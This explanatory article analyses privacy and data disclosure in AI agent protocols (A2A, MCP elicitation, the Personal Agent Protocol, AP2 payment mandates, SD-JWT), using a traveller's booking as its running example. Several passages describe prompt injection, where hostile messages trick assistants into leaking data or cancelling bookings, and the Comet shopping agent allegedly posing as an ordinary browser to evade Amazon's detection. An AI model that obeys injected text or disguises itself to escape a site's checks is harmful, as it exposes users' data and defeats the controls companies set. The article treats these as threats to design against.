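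The extension mechanism also favours the server. A company can mark an extension as required, and its agent then rejects clients that don't support it, but clients have no equivalent. If the assistant asks for a privacy extension that the company's agent doesn't support, the agent SHOULD ignore the extension and continue without it. The assistant might therefore send the passport number believing it had attached conditions, unless it first checked the Agent Card for the extension and stopped if it wasn't there.

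Contracts have a similar limitation. Two firms can negotiate a data agreement before connecting their agents, and the specification leaves several matters for them to settle that way. A consumer whose assistant contacts a travel company for the first time has only the company's standard terms. The reply therefore justifies keeping a full privacy vocabulary out of the core protocol, but it doesn't explain why the card has an optional link for an icon and none for the terms that apply.

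### Seven proposed changes

In May 2025, Louck, Stulman and Dvir suggested going further and changing the protocol itself. Their *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* concerns payment details, identity documents and other sensitive data, and uses a holiday booking as its example. It has seven parts, most of which version 1.0 covers weakly or not at all:

| Proposal | Position in version 1.0 |
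|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens, so that a stolen login soon stops working | Credentials SHOULD be rotated periodically; no maximum lifetime |
| Strong customer authentication: two independent proofs of identity before a payment | No requirement; each agent picks its login scheme |
| Granular scopes: a token permits one narrow action | Cards can list scopes, but each company decides how broad they are |
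| Explicit consent before sensitive data moves | No consent step for data; an agent can pause a task for authorisation |
| Direct transfer of sensitive data from the user to the service | The default for credentials only |
| One approval for several linked transactions | Nothing |
| Compliance with payment industry standards | Only the general duty to obey data protection law |

Direct transfer would help the traveller most. If she typed her passport number into the airline's own page, neither her assistant nor the travel company's agent would hold a copy, so a hostile message could not trick either of them into revealing it. Granular scopes would help if the company's agent used her token to fetch data from other services.

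The evidence for the proposal is thin. Its first version relied on the holiday example and earlier research. A later revision added tests with hostile prompts and reported much less leakage with little extra delay. This is roughly what one would expect, since an agent can't leak a number it never received. The tests don't show whether companies would adopt the changes or whether users would read the consent requests. None of the seven changes limits how long the final recipient keeps the data, and the airline would have the passport number under every version of the scheme.

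### Elicitation in MCP

If the travel company offered a booking tool instead of an agent, the assistant would reach it through MCP. The assistant's software would be the client and the company would run the server. Each tool comes with a schema that lists its inputs, so the assistant can see before calling either tool that `book_flight` takes a passport number and `search_flights` doesn't. An Agent Card lacks this information. The company could still ask for more than it needs by requiring a passport number in `search_flights` too, but the assistant would see this before sending anything.

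Sometimes a tool needs a fact in the middle of a task. MCP's procedure for this is elicitation, in which the server asks the user for more information through the client. The current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July 2026. For the Lisbon trip it would work like this:

1. The assistant calls the booking tool.
2. The server replies that it requires input and includes a request, which is either a form or a web address.
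3. The assistant's software shows the request to the traveller, along with the name of the server that sent it.
4. She accepts, declines or cancels.
5. The software repeats the original call with her response attached.

A form consists of simple fields for text, numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list. The company could send this one:

```json
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
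    "mode": "form",
    "message": "We need these details to prepare your quote.",
    "requestedSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "passport_number": { "type": "string" },
        "medical_conditions": { "type": "string" }
      },
      "required": ["passport_number"]
    }
  }
}
```

This is better than a question in A2A in some respects. The server MUST include a message explaining why it is asking, and the form separates required fields from optional ones. The client MUST let the user review and change her answers before it sends them, so an assistant that filled in the form from the health notes and sent it without showing her would break the rules. But the explanation can be as uninformative as the one above, and the request has no fields for onward sharing or retention.

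### What counts as sensitive

Servers MUST NOT use forms to ask for sensitive information, which MCP defines as secrets and credentials that grant access or authorise transactions, such as passwords, API keys (codes that give a program access to a service) and payment credentials. Servers may decide whether to ask for names, email addresses and similar profile data. Passport numbers and medical conditions appear on neither list. Under the definition as written, the company is probably allowed to ask for both in a form, and the traveller's protection is that she can refuse.

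Servers MUST request credentials through the other route, which MCP calls URL mode. The server sends a web address, and the client shows it to the user in full and opens it only if she agrees. She then types her card details into the company's own page. The client MUST open the page in a way that prevents both itself and the language model from reading what she enters. The server MUST NOT put personal information in the address, and it MUST check that the person who opens the page is the one who started the request. Without that check, an attacker could send the link to somebody else and get access to that person's account.

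URL mode protects the traveller's secrets from her own assistant and from any program between her and the company, but not from the company, which receives everything she types and can store it. Because her assistant can't read the page, it also can't warn her if the company asks for more than the booking needs. This tradeoff is a good one for a card number, because she knows that a payment requires one, but it may not be for a long medical questionnaire.

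The rule used to be broader. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced elicitation in the June 2025 version and prohibited servers from using it to request sensitive information, which could reasonably have been read as covering a passport number or a diagnosis. However, servers still needed credentials, and the Model Context Protocol proposal for URL mode argued that without a standard route they would fall back on insecure practices such as asking for API keys in forms. The November 2025 version therefore added URL mode, and Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) already had the narrow definition of sensitive information. This gave credentials a safer route, but health data and identity documents arguably lost the protection of the older wording. The same revision strengthened the client's duties by changing SHOULD to MUST in the requirements that applications make clear which server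 is asking and let users edit their answers.

The July 2026 version kept the rule on sensitive information but changed how servers send questions. Servers used to send them over a connection that stayed open. They now return a question as the result of the client's call, and the client answers by calling again. A server may now ask questions only while it is handling a request from the client, which earlier versions recommended but didn't require. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that every question now traces back to something the user or her agent started. For example, the travel company can't send the traveller an unprompted questionnaire months after her trip.

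Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists the removal of sessions, which the protocol used to link one call to the next. The company can still link calls and keep data from them, because its server can give the client an identifier to send back with each call and store any data under that identifier. Another change requires servers to label some results, including lists of tools and the contents of resources, with how long they stay fresh and whether shared intermediaries may cache them. So the company can now attach a storage instruction to some of the data it sends to the assistant, but the traveller can't attach one to the answers she sends to the company.

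### Declining a request

MCP distinguishes declining, where the user says no, from cancelling, where she closes the window without choosing. Clients MUST offer both options and servers MUST handle both, but a server doesn't have to provide the service without the data. If the traveller declines to give her passport number for a quote, the company may offer an alternative or refuse to quote. If she cancels, it may ask again later. People who see the same form several times tend to fill it in, so a right to decline is more useful when the assistant saves the first refusal and repeats it.

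These rules apply only if the software supports elicitation, which is optional. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits, but that figure covers the whole protocol, not elicitation specifically. In the same announcement, the database company Supabase says it had wanted to support elicitation for some time, but the old design had made it difficult. A server whose client doesn't support elicitation can still return an ordinary text result such as "please call again with the passport number". The language model might then look up the number and send it, and the rules on forms wouldn't apply.

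### Published Agent Cards and Eon's experience

Public evidence on how companies use A2A is limited. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a running count by the API directory APIs.io, found 421 providers with a published card. Of these, 258 passed the directory's structural checks, 124 failed an important check, and 36 served the card from an outdated address. APIs.io concludes that "most published agent cards are not A2A", although 61% passed its checks.

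Even that percentage is a doubtful measure of conformance to version 1.0. APIs.io marks cards down for using `supportedInterfaces`, a field that version 1.0 requires, so some good 1.0 cards have probably failed. Many of the cards that passed declare version 0.3, so some of them may be out of date. The published criteria cover only structure, so a card can pass without any information about how the company handles data.

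Eon, a cloud data company, has published a more useful account. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter describes Eon's assistant, Buzz, which answers questions about a company's data by passing them to specialist agents. About twenty of these run inside the same service, but Eon had to move three out and connected those through A2A. Eon was still using A2A version 0.3 in August 2026. Schifter writes that Eon would choose A2A again, mainly because of the Agent Card. A customer's administrator can paste in a new agent's address, and Buzz uses the skills and examples on the agent's card to determine when to call it.

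Eon found two things that A2A does not carry. One was provenance, meaning where an answer came from. If an agent reports that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, someone else needs supporting data to check the number, so Eon wrote an extension that sends that data with the answer. This supports leaving such matters to extensions, at least where one company controls both agents.

The other was the identity of the person asking. In Buzz, the meaning of "active customer" can depend on the asker's team and region, and the remote agent should read only the data that this person is allowed to see. A2A had no dedicated field for the person's identity, so Eon put it in the context ID, in the form `ADK/{app}/{user}/{session}`. The remote agent parses the ID and uses the person's own token to read the data. Schifter warns against copying this carelessly, because version 1.0 advises clients not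 to invent context IDs unless they know how the server will process them. She would like the specification to include a dedicated field for the asker's identity.

When an employee asks about her own company's data, such a field would improve privacy, since the remote agent could refuse to show data that her role doesn't cover. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, sees the same unsolved problem across the industry: when a request has passed through several agents, it is unclear whose login the last system should accept. The traveller, by contrast, would lose privacy if her assistant sent a name or a permanent user ID with every price enquiry. Each company would know who was asking before she had decided to buy anything, and companies could match their records. Flanagan (2026) raises this issue in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written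 after a meeting of internet standards groups in San Francisco, and asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what it means for the people they act for. An airline needs a verified name to issue a ticket, but not to quote a fare. A sign-in scheme for agents has to serve both cases, and the Personal Agent Protocol is one attempt at it.

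## Customer sign-in under the Personal Agent Protocol

The Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, lets a person's assistant approach a company as a guest and sign in to the person's account only if the task requires it. Meta and Sierra, a maker of customer service agents, announced it on 6 October 2026 and released version 1.0 on 13 November. A2A and MCP carry messages between programs, whereas a company can use Poppy to learn which customer an assistant works for and what that customer allows it to do in the account.

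### Blocked or unlimited

Without such a protocol, an assistant that has to change a flight usually logs in with the customer's password and clicks through the airline's website. It can then do anything the customer can, so she can't let it look up a booking without also letting it cancel one. The airline can block the assistant, but that also stops it from looking up fares. The Personal Agent Protocol's home page, *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, argues that this can't last, because companies are putting more and more effort into detecting agents, and agents are putting more and more into avoiding detection.

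One such conflict reached court in November 2025, when Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser contains an agent that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts. Amazon alleged that Comet hid the agent by presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that a user's agent should have the same permissions as the user. Meta's Muse raises the same question because, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, it opens its own browser and pays with a card generated for each purchase. Amazon, Google and Anthropic were not among Poppy's announced partners on 11 October, according to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) by poppy.md, an independent tracker.

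Poppy lets companies and customers give an agent partial access. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a detailed Korean account of the release, gives the example of an airline that lets any agent search for flights but shows a customer's itinerary only to an agent she has signed in. The customer can let the agent see the itinerary without letting it change anything, and the airline can require her approval before a purchase.

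### Scopes, from two to many

Poppy builds on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account. The user logs in on the company's page, and the company gives the program a token. The token carries one or more scopes, each naming a kind of access. The company's server checks the token on every request and refuses anything outside the token's scopes. If a hostile message tricked the traveller's assistant into trying to cancel her holiday, the server would refuse the request if the token had only a reading scope.

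Programs often ask for more scopes than they need. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026) reports that agents request every permission they might ever use. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, now lets developers mark some scopes as optional so that users can decline them. This helps only as far as the developer wants it to.

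The first draft of Poppy, version 0.1 of 9 October, let the customer choose between read-only and write access, and poppy.md listed finer limits as future work. For the Lisbon trip, read access might expose every trip she has booked when the assistant needs to see only one, and write access would let the assistant cancel a holiday as well as book one.

In version 1.0, a company can define narrower scopes and explain what each is for. The travel company's `poppy.json` file might contain this, adapted from the specification's sample as PyTorchKR reproduces it:

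```json
{
  "protocol_version": "1.0",
  "auth": {
    "scopes": {
      "trips:read": "See your trips. Needed to find one to change",
      "trips:write": "Book, change or cancel trips",
      "passports": "See saved passport details. Not needed for a quote"
    },
    "scope_hints": {
      "trips:read": { "changes": "none", "personal_data": true },
      "trips:write": { "changes": "irreversible", "personal_data": true }
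    }
  }
}
```

The assistant can read in the description of the `passports` scope that a quote doesn't require passport details. This is a small disclosure norm, and an Agent Card has no field for it. But the company writes the descriptions and decides what each scope covers, so it could put trips, passports and meal requests under a single scope. The `personal_data` hint in the sample is either true or false, so it would have the same value for a surname as for a diagnosis.

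Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, expects most customers to accept the recommended defaults rather than choose scopes themselves. If they do, who sets the defaults will matter more than the range of scopes on offer.

### One visit to the travel company

The assistant first fetches `poppy.json` from a fixed address on the travel company's website. The file identifies the company and gives the address of its login server, the scopes, and any APIs (interfaces for programs) or agent the company offers. The assistant then checks that the login server's own file lists the company's domain. Without this check, a dishonest site could name an unrelated login server.

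Next, the assistant opens a signed-out session and asks for fares on the traveller's dates. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software that implements both sides of draft 0.1. In this software, the assistant's requests carry signatures that show which agent product sent them, and the company knows the user only by a pairwise identifier, an ID that differs for each company. The assistant also proves with every request that it holds a private key, so a thief who copied only its token could not use it. The exception is connections through MCP, where anyone who holds the token can use it, but only at one server.

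On Wednesday the traveller decides to buy and has to sign in. Under Direct Sign-In, she signs in and chooses the scopes on the company's own page. Under Mediated Sign-In, which a company may refuse to offer, the assistant's software passes on the credentials the company asks for, such as an email address and password. The company can allow fewer scopes for one type of sign-in than for another, for example by limiting mediated sign-in to reading. Charles's software also has a Device Sign-In. In OAuth's version, the user approves the login on a second device, such as her phone.

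The assistant can now use the company's API, browse its website or talk to its agent. Conversations consist of text and structured data, and the traveller can take over from her assistant at any point. For purchases, Charles's software supports an extension called Operations. The company proposes an exact action, the traveller approves that version, and the company carries it out at most once. If the fare rises after she approves, the new fare creates a new version, which she must also approve. She can also approve a standing permission with limits on each of its terms.

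After a customer signs in, her assistant keeps its access to her account until she or the company revokes it. Someone who signed in to book a week in Lisbon may find months later that her assistant can still read her account.

| Step | The company learns | The assistant learns |
|---|---|---|
| `poppy.json` | That someone requested the file | The scopes, the login address and how to reach the company's agent |
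| Signed-out session | Which agent product is asking, a pairwise identifier, her dates and any questions | Fares and general terms |
| Sign-in | Which customer she is | That the login worked; in mediated sign-in, its software also handles her password |
| Scopes | What she permits | Whatever the scopes open, such as earlier trips |
| Conversation | Everything the assistant writes, and whether a person or an AI is writing | The company's offers, and whether a person or an AI is making them |
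| Revocation | That access has ended | Nothing further, but it may keep what it has already read |

### Guest access and pairwise identifiers

Guest access benefits the traveller most because she can compare fares at five companies without giving any of them her name, much as people do when they shop in person. However, each company decides what guests can do. If a company quotes fares only to signed-in customers, the assistant has to sign in or go elsewhere.

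The pairwise identifier protects her from companies that compare their records. OpenID Connect, an older sign-in standard, describes one way to make such identifiers:

`ID = SHA-256(company's domain + user's account number + secret value)`

SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length code that nobody can practically reverse. The travel company and the hotel have different domains, so they get different codes for the same traveller. Neither can work out the other's code without the secret value, which the identity provider keeps.

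Companies may still be able to link a person's records through other information sent with these identifiers, so Charles's claim that a company never learns who the person is elsewhere is true only of the identifier itself. Once she books, the airline and the hotel both have her name, and probably her email address, and can use those to match their records. Even as a guest she may stand out if two companies receive a question on the same evening about the same week, a nut allergy and a fridge. A pairwise identifier also normally stays the same at one company, which could use it like a cookie to recognise her on her next visit.

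The identifiers don't hide anything from the firm that runs the assistant, because that firm knows all of them. Neely points out that a party that sees sessions across many businesses learns patterns of demand that no single business can see, and could use them for targeted advertising or to charge different customers different prices. Meta runs Muse and earns most of its money from advertising. If someone uses Muse to compare five travel companies, Meta learns more about her search than any of those companies does.

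### Passwords and the language model

In Charles's software, the customer's credentials never reach the language model, even in mediated sign-in. An ordinary program handles them, so a hostile message can't trick the model into revealing a password. The developers check this separation with canary tests, which look for credentials in logs, error messages, web addresses, traces and the model's input, where none should appear. After an independent review of an earlier version, they limited the number of attempts at a mediated sign-in and made other fixes.

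These tests cover one implementation and don't show how Muse or any other assistant handles passwords. Direct sign-in is safer for the traveller because she types the password into the company's page, so no part of the assistant has to handle it. Neither type of sign-in protects her passport number or health notes, which the model may need to read. MCP's separate route for credentials doesn't cover these kinds of data either.

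Each side also labels its speaker as a person or an AI, which solves a smaller problem. A company's agent may hand the conversation over to an employee, and without a label the traveller's assistant might not notice that the recipient, in Nissenbaum's terms, has changed. The traveller may be content for a booking program to know about her fridge but not for an employee to read about it, or the other way round. The label is only the other side's claim, though, and it covers only who is speaking at the moment, so an employee can still read the transcript of a conversation with an AI the next day.

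### The session that follows the customer

A Poppy session covers the company's API, its website and conversations with its agent. The project's home page presents this to companies as a way to understand customer behaviour across channels. According to poppy.md, a question asked before sign-in and a change made to an order afterwards count as the same visit.

This undoes part of the benefit of guest access for the traveller. Suppose her assistant asks as a guest whether Thursday flights are cheaper, looks at the page on travelling with insulin, and then signs in to book. The company can now add the question and the page visit to her customer record. She would do better to end the guest session and book in a new one, although the company could still use a stable pairwise identifier to connect the two.

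The single session also benefits her. When the assistant browses the website, its browser proves which session it belongs to, and the company applies her permissions to each page. A read-only assistant therefore remains read-only on the website, whereas a password would have given it full control. To enforce this, the company needs to know which permissions apply to the current request, but it doesn't need to keep a combined record of everything she looked at. A rule that separated guest enquiries from customer records would therefore reduce security only slightly.

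### What the company's agent may ask and keep

Scopes mostly control what an assistant can get from the company or do there, but most of the traveller's private information would go from her assistant to the company. If the company's agent asks in conversation whether she has any medical conditions, her assistant needs no scope to answer, and a read-only token won't stop it from sending the health notes. She may have chosen "read-only" because she believed it would protect her information, but it only prevents changes to her bookings.

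In October, the home page listed discovery, sign-in, sessions, interfaces, web access, conversations and extensions as the protocol's building blocks. None of these was a rule about what a company's agent may ask or how long the company may keep the answers. Revoking the assistant's access to the company doesn't fill this gap, because the company still has the transcript. An extension could add such rules, possibly using MyTerms agreements.

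The Principal Agent Protocol, a less well-known protocol with the same initials, does address retention. Baur Software's *Hard questions, honest answers* explains that a sender can attach `no_retention: true` to a piece of data. The receiving agent must then run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which code it is running. The user's device also signs a mandate that names the agent, the permitted actions, the types of data and the duration of each session. These rules are much closer to a full disclosure norm than a choice of scopes is, but they are harder to adopt because every company that receives such data needs special hardware and code that someone has checked. An airline also has to keep some passenger data at least until the flight, so the flag would suit a price enquiry better than a ticket purchase.

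### From draft to deployment

In *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*, Lane (2026) counts four drafts in the first month. Besides the narrower scopes, PyTorchKR lists four changes in version 1.0. Companies can now adopt the protocol in stages, starting with the basic functions. The specification uses existing standards more carefully. Companies have more ways to give agents guidance and receive feedback from them. Industries can add functions through extensions, the first of which is for commerce and was written with help from Shopify.

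Rival protocols partly overlap with Poppy. Decagon, which also makes customer service agents, launched the Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol (PACT) with Instinct on the same day Poppy launched. According to poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), PACT has since become an input to Poppy's working group, "at least on paper".

Poppy spread quickly because large platforms switched it on for their users. According to Sierra, Muse looks for a `poppy.json` file on every site it visits, every Shopify store publishes one automatically, and more than a hundred organisations are design partners. But when PyTorchKR examined the files of three Shopify stores on 17 November, all three still used version 0.4, as did the file of Mercury, a business banking service. Versions 0.4 and 1.0 are incompatible, so an assistant that supported only 1.0 could not have used any of them. Four files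 are a small sample, and Shopify could presumably update all its stores at once. A published file shows that an assistant can find the company, but it is little evidence of which limits customers can set.

Sierra named three companies as live users, but they are at different stages. Mercury's customers can have an assistant check balances, sort expenses and request transfers, which Mercury sends only after the account's normal approval process. Synchrony, a consumer finance company, is still exploring what to offer.

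Turkish Airlines is the closest to the Lisbon example. Agents can look up fares, flight status and stopovers, and can retrieve a booking with its reference number and the passenger's surname. Those two details therefore work like a password. An assistant that forwards a booking confirmation to the hotel to prove the arrival date may also enable the hotel's agent to open the booking. Members of the airline's loyalty programme can have an agent look for business class upgrades, and they approve the purchase before paying. The airline is still developing a way to complete a purchase within the conversation, and signed approvals and payments tied to them are still planned for the protocol itself.

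## Payment credentials that reveal only selected facts

When the traveller pays for her trip by card, data about her goes not only to the travel company but also to the wallet or bank that holds her card, the company's payment processor and a card network. The network needs the amount and the recipient to move the money, but not her destination, Lisbon. The company needs to know which package she bought and can take payment without seeing her card number. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an extension for A2A and MCP, splits this information between two signed documents. It also uses selective disclosure, which reveals some facts from a signed document and hides the rest without invalidating the signature.

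AP2 is still being developed. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would develop specifications for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. According to its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, a working group will evaluate both and develop them further. Early coverage of AP2 described Intent, Cart and Payment mandates, but version 0.2 uses open and closed mandates instead, according to FARIGATE, a vendor whose software checks agent payments.

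### Two mandates for one purchase

A mandate is a signed statement of what a user has authorised an agent to do or buy. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, each purchase needs a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. A closed mandate authorises one finished purchase. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent will complete later, and it includes the agent's public key so that no other agent can use the mandate.

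| Mandate | Content for the Lisbon trip | Who signs | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | Acceptable packages and travel companies | The traveller | The travel company |
| Open Payment | A price limit, acceptable payees and cards | The traveller | The credential provider, the payment processor and possibly the card network |
| Closed Checkout | The exact flight and hotel | The traveller, or her assistant if she is away | The travel company |
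| Closed Payment | The exact price, payee and card | The traveller, or her assistant if she is away | The credential provider, the payment processor and possibly the card network |

The credential provider is whoever holds the card details, such as a digital wallet. If the traveller is present, she needs only the closed mandates:

1. Her assistant and the company's agent agree on a flight and hotel for €1,640. The company signs this basket.
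2. The assistant asks the credential provider which cards she has and picks one. It sees only a short description, such as "Card ••••4242".
3. The assistant drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", for example a screen in her phone's wallet.
4. She reads them and approves with her fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs them.
5. The assistant sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token. The provider may share the mandate with the card network first.
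6. The assistant sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the travel company. The company compares the mandate with the basket it signed, and its processor takes the payment.
7. The company and the processor each return a signed receipt.

The trusted surface MUST run on ordinary code with no language model. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that the designers treat every agent as a potential attacker because they consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection, in which a hostile message takes control of a model. Such a message might cause the assistant to draft a mandate for a cruise, but the traveller would see the cruise on the screen, and the assistant cannot sign for her.

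She could also tell the assistant to book without her as soon as the price falls below a limit. In that case she signs the open mandates in advance. When the assistant finds a suitable package, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends each recipient the open and closed versions together. The recipient checks that the purchase meets her conditions.

AP2 also lets the firm that provides the assistant sign with its key instead of hers, after the trusted surface has obtained her approval. She then doesn't need a credential in advance, but the travel company and the credential provider have to trust the firm's word that she agreed.

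### What each party sees

The assistant sees the basket, the price, the description of the card and the contents of both mandates, which is more than any other party sees. AP2 leaves the full card number to specialised payment companies, so a hijacked assistant cannot reveal it.

The travel company sees the basket, which it wrote, and the Checkout Mandate. The credential provider and the card network see the payee, the amount and the card. They receive a hash of the basket instead of its contents, which they can't recover from the hash. The same hash appears in the Checkout Mandate, so anyone who later holds both documents can show that they belong together. The network can still guess from the payee's name that she bought a holiday.

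A hash alone would not hide the basket, because the company sells a limited number of packages. An employee at the network could request each one, hash it and look for a match. AP2 therefore requires the company's signature to include fresh random data, which gives identical baskets different hashes.

The Payment Mandate also has an optional field, `risk_data`, for signals that the trusted surface collects when the user approves. These are presumably meant to help detect fraud, but the documentation sets no limit on what they may contain. For example, a trusted surface could include the traveller's location, and the credential provider would receive it with the price.

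The division by role also depends on different firms playing the roles. AP2 permits one firm to play several or all of them. If the company behind the assistant also provides the trusted surface and holds the cards, it sees both the itinerary and the payment. A travel company may process its own payments. Firms that keep the roles separate may still share mandates under their own agreements, which AP2 does not regulate.

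EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip-card standards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would give participants in a card payment access to information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do, information that merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange today. Sharing it could settle disputes about purchases that the customer says she never wanted, but could also reveal her conditions, including her price limit, to more companies.

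### The budget ceiling in an open mandate

Suppose the traveller goes to bed after authorising her assistant to spend up to €2,000. The open Payment Mandate then contains this condition, with the amount in cents:

```json
{
  "type": "payment.amount_range",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "max": 200000
}
```

The credential provider needs the figure to check that a price of €1,640 is within her limit. AP2 puts the condition in the Payment Mandate, so the travel company should never receive it, but the company may be able to read it anyway. In AP2's example of a purchase without the user present, the assistant sends the merchant a payment token that contains the Payment Mandates, and the merchant's processor checks the contents. *AP2 Mandates*, which fits AP2 into the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping protocol, also puts the payment mandate in the order's token field.

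A signature protects a mandate against changes but doesn't encrypt it. Unless the credential provider encrypts the token or replaces the mandate with a reference, the travel company can read the ceiling before it reaches the processor. A company that processes its own payments will see the ceiling either way.

By this stage, the company has signed a basket at €1,640. But it could reject the mandate, say the package has sold out and offer another for €1,980. AP2 allows the assistant to present an open mandate again once it has a signed rejection, so the second offer could succeed. Even an honest company would know, the next time the traveller booked, how much she had been prepared to pay. She can avoid revealing her limit by approving the final basket herself, because the closed Payment Mandate contains only the final price. If she can't be present, she can set the limit at the price she hopes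 to pay instead of the most she would accept, at the risk of missing a package priced between the two.

Selective disclosure works better for conditions other than the price limit. The traveller may have authorised purchases from any of three travel companies. Her assistant can hide each name separately, and under AP2 it MUST reveal only what the recipient needs to check the purchase. Each company therefore sees its own name and two unreadable codes. The codes still reveal that she was considering two other companies, so the trusted surface MAY add decoys to disguise the number. The price limit can't be hidden from the credential provider, which needs to compare it with the price.

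The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released in September 2025, puts the limits on the payment token. When the customer confirms an order, the assistant's platform sends her card details to a payment processor, along with the merchant's identity, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The processor returns a token that only this merchant can use, up to that amount and before that time. The merchant never receives the card number, and a thief who copied the token could do little with it. The protocol's original design has no counterpart to AP2's user-signed mandates, so it shares less information about the customer's wishes but also gives the merchant less evidence if she later denies placing the order. The platform should set the maximum at the agreed price. If it used her budget ceiling, the merchant could charge more than she had agreed to pay, and would also learn the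 ceiling if it can read the token's limits.

### How selective disclosure works

AP2 mandates use the SD-JWT format. "SD" stands for selective disclosure, and a JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed data. SD-JWT can also hold an identity document. Suppose a passport office issues the traveller a digital credential with four claims: her name, her birth date, whether she is over 18, and her passport number. Her hotel accepts only adults and asks for proof of age.

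**Salt.** The passport office generates a long random value, called a salt, for each claim. It puts the salt in a short list with the claim's name and value. Each list is a "disclosure" (real salts are longer than these):

```json
["r8Vn4p", "name", "Maria Weber"]
["Lq2x7d", "birth_date", "1991-03-14"]
["c0Tz9m", "over_18", true]
["w5Hk1s", "passport_number", "X1234567"]
```

**Hash.** The office encodes each disclosure as a string of letters and digits and computes its SHA-256 hash. For the third claim:

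`H3 = SHA-256(encoded form of ["c0Tz9m", "over_18", true])`

**Sign.** The office puts the four hashes in the credential, in mixed order, and signs it. The credential also contains the traveller's public key:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://passports.example",
  "_sd_alg": "sha-256",
  "_sd": ["H2", "H4", "H1", "H3"],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "the traveller's public key" }
}
```

The traveller's wallet stores the signed credential and all four disclosures.

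**Reveal.** For the hotel, the wallet sends the signed credential, the third disclosure and a proof that the traveller holds the matching private key:

`signed credential ~ third disclosure ~ proof of key`

**Verify.** The hotel checks the passport office's signature, hashes the disclosure it received and finds the result, H3, in the signed list. This confirms that the passport office vouched for `over_18: true`. The proof of key is a fresh signature that covers the hotel's name, a hash of what the wallet sent and usually a random number chosen by the hotel. It prevents someone who copied the message from using it to pose as the traveller elsewhere.

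The hotel also holds H1, H2 and H4, but it cannot read them because every disclosure includes a random salt, which makes guessing the contents impractical. Without a salt, the hotel could hash each of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century and find her birth date almost at once. Passport numbers are harder to guess, but an ordinary graphics card can compute a billion hashes in seconds.

The wallet can show or hide a claim, but it cannot calculate a new one. If the passport office had left out `over_18`, the traveller would have to reveal her whole birth date. Selective disclosure is also of little use when she buys the flight, because the airline needs her name and passport number.

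These credentials also can't protect facts that a negotiation reveals. In *From Conversations to Commitments*, Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) worked through a case in which an airline's agent books rooms for stranded passengers at three competing hotels. They concluded that a fixed program can control the release of approved facts but can't limit what a counter-offer reveals, because its price depends on the other hotels' offers. Similarly, if the traveller's assistant offers €1,500 for a package, the offer reveals something about her budget, even though no credential contains the figure.

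### Agent Cards with hidden fields

An ordinary Agent Card shows every reader the same information. In *SD Agent*, Nandakumar and Jennings (2026), two engineers at Cisco, propose writing it as an SD-JWT, which they call an SD-Card. Their document is an informational Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the IETF, and not a standard. The February 2026 version was set to expire on 1 September 2026.

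Under the proposal, a registry checks an agent's identity and issues its card. The agent's name, description, version and public key are always visible. The agent can choose which readers see its skills, additional addresses, login methods and the organisation behind it. The travel company could show the public that its agent books trips, but let only its partner hotels see that the agent also arranges bulk discounts.

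The public is supposed to see only the names of an agent's skills, but the draft's sample card puts all the skills and their full descriptions into a single disclosure, so a reader gets either all of this information or none of it. A registry could solve this by hashing each skill's name and description separately.

More seriously, the examples use the same salt for every field. Anyone who receives one disclosure learns the salt and can then test guesses about the hidden fields. The draft's privacy section correctly assumes a different salt for each disclosure, but a developer who copied the examples would lose that protection. The verification instructions also wrongly tell the reader to hash the decoded disclosure. The registry hashed the encoded one, so the results would not match.

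The privacy section also states that verifiers, the parties that check a card, SHOULD NOT request more disclosures than an authorisation decision requires. Operators SHOULD replace cards periodically and consider separate cards for separate groups of partners. Nandakumar and Jennings argue that using different salts, together with batches of cards for the same agent, prevents companies from linking the agent's appearances.

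This argument does not account for the fields that every reader sees. Each card includes an identifier, `sub`, which MUST stay the same whenever the registry issues a new card for the agent. Two companies that compare this field can tell that they dealt with the same agent, whatever salts the registry used. A travel company has no reason to mind, because it wants customers to recognise its agent. But if a personal assistant that serves one traveller had such a card, its identifier would work like a permanent tracking number for her.

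### Linking and copying a credential

The traveller's passport credential has a similar weakness. If she proves her age to the hotel and later to a car rental firm, both receive the same signature, four hashes and public key, so they can match their records even though neither knows her name. A sign-in scheme that gives each company a pairwise identifier would do little to prevent this if her assistant then showed them all the same credential.

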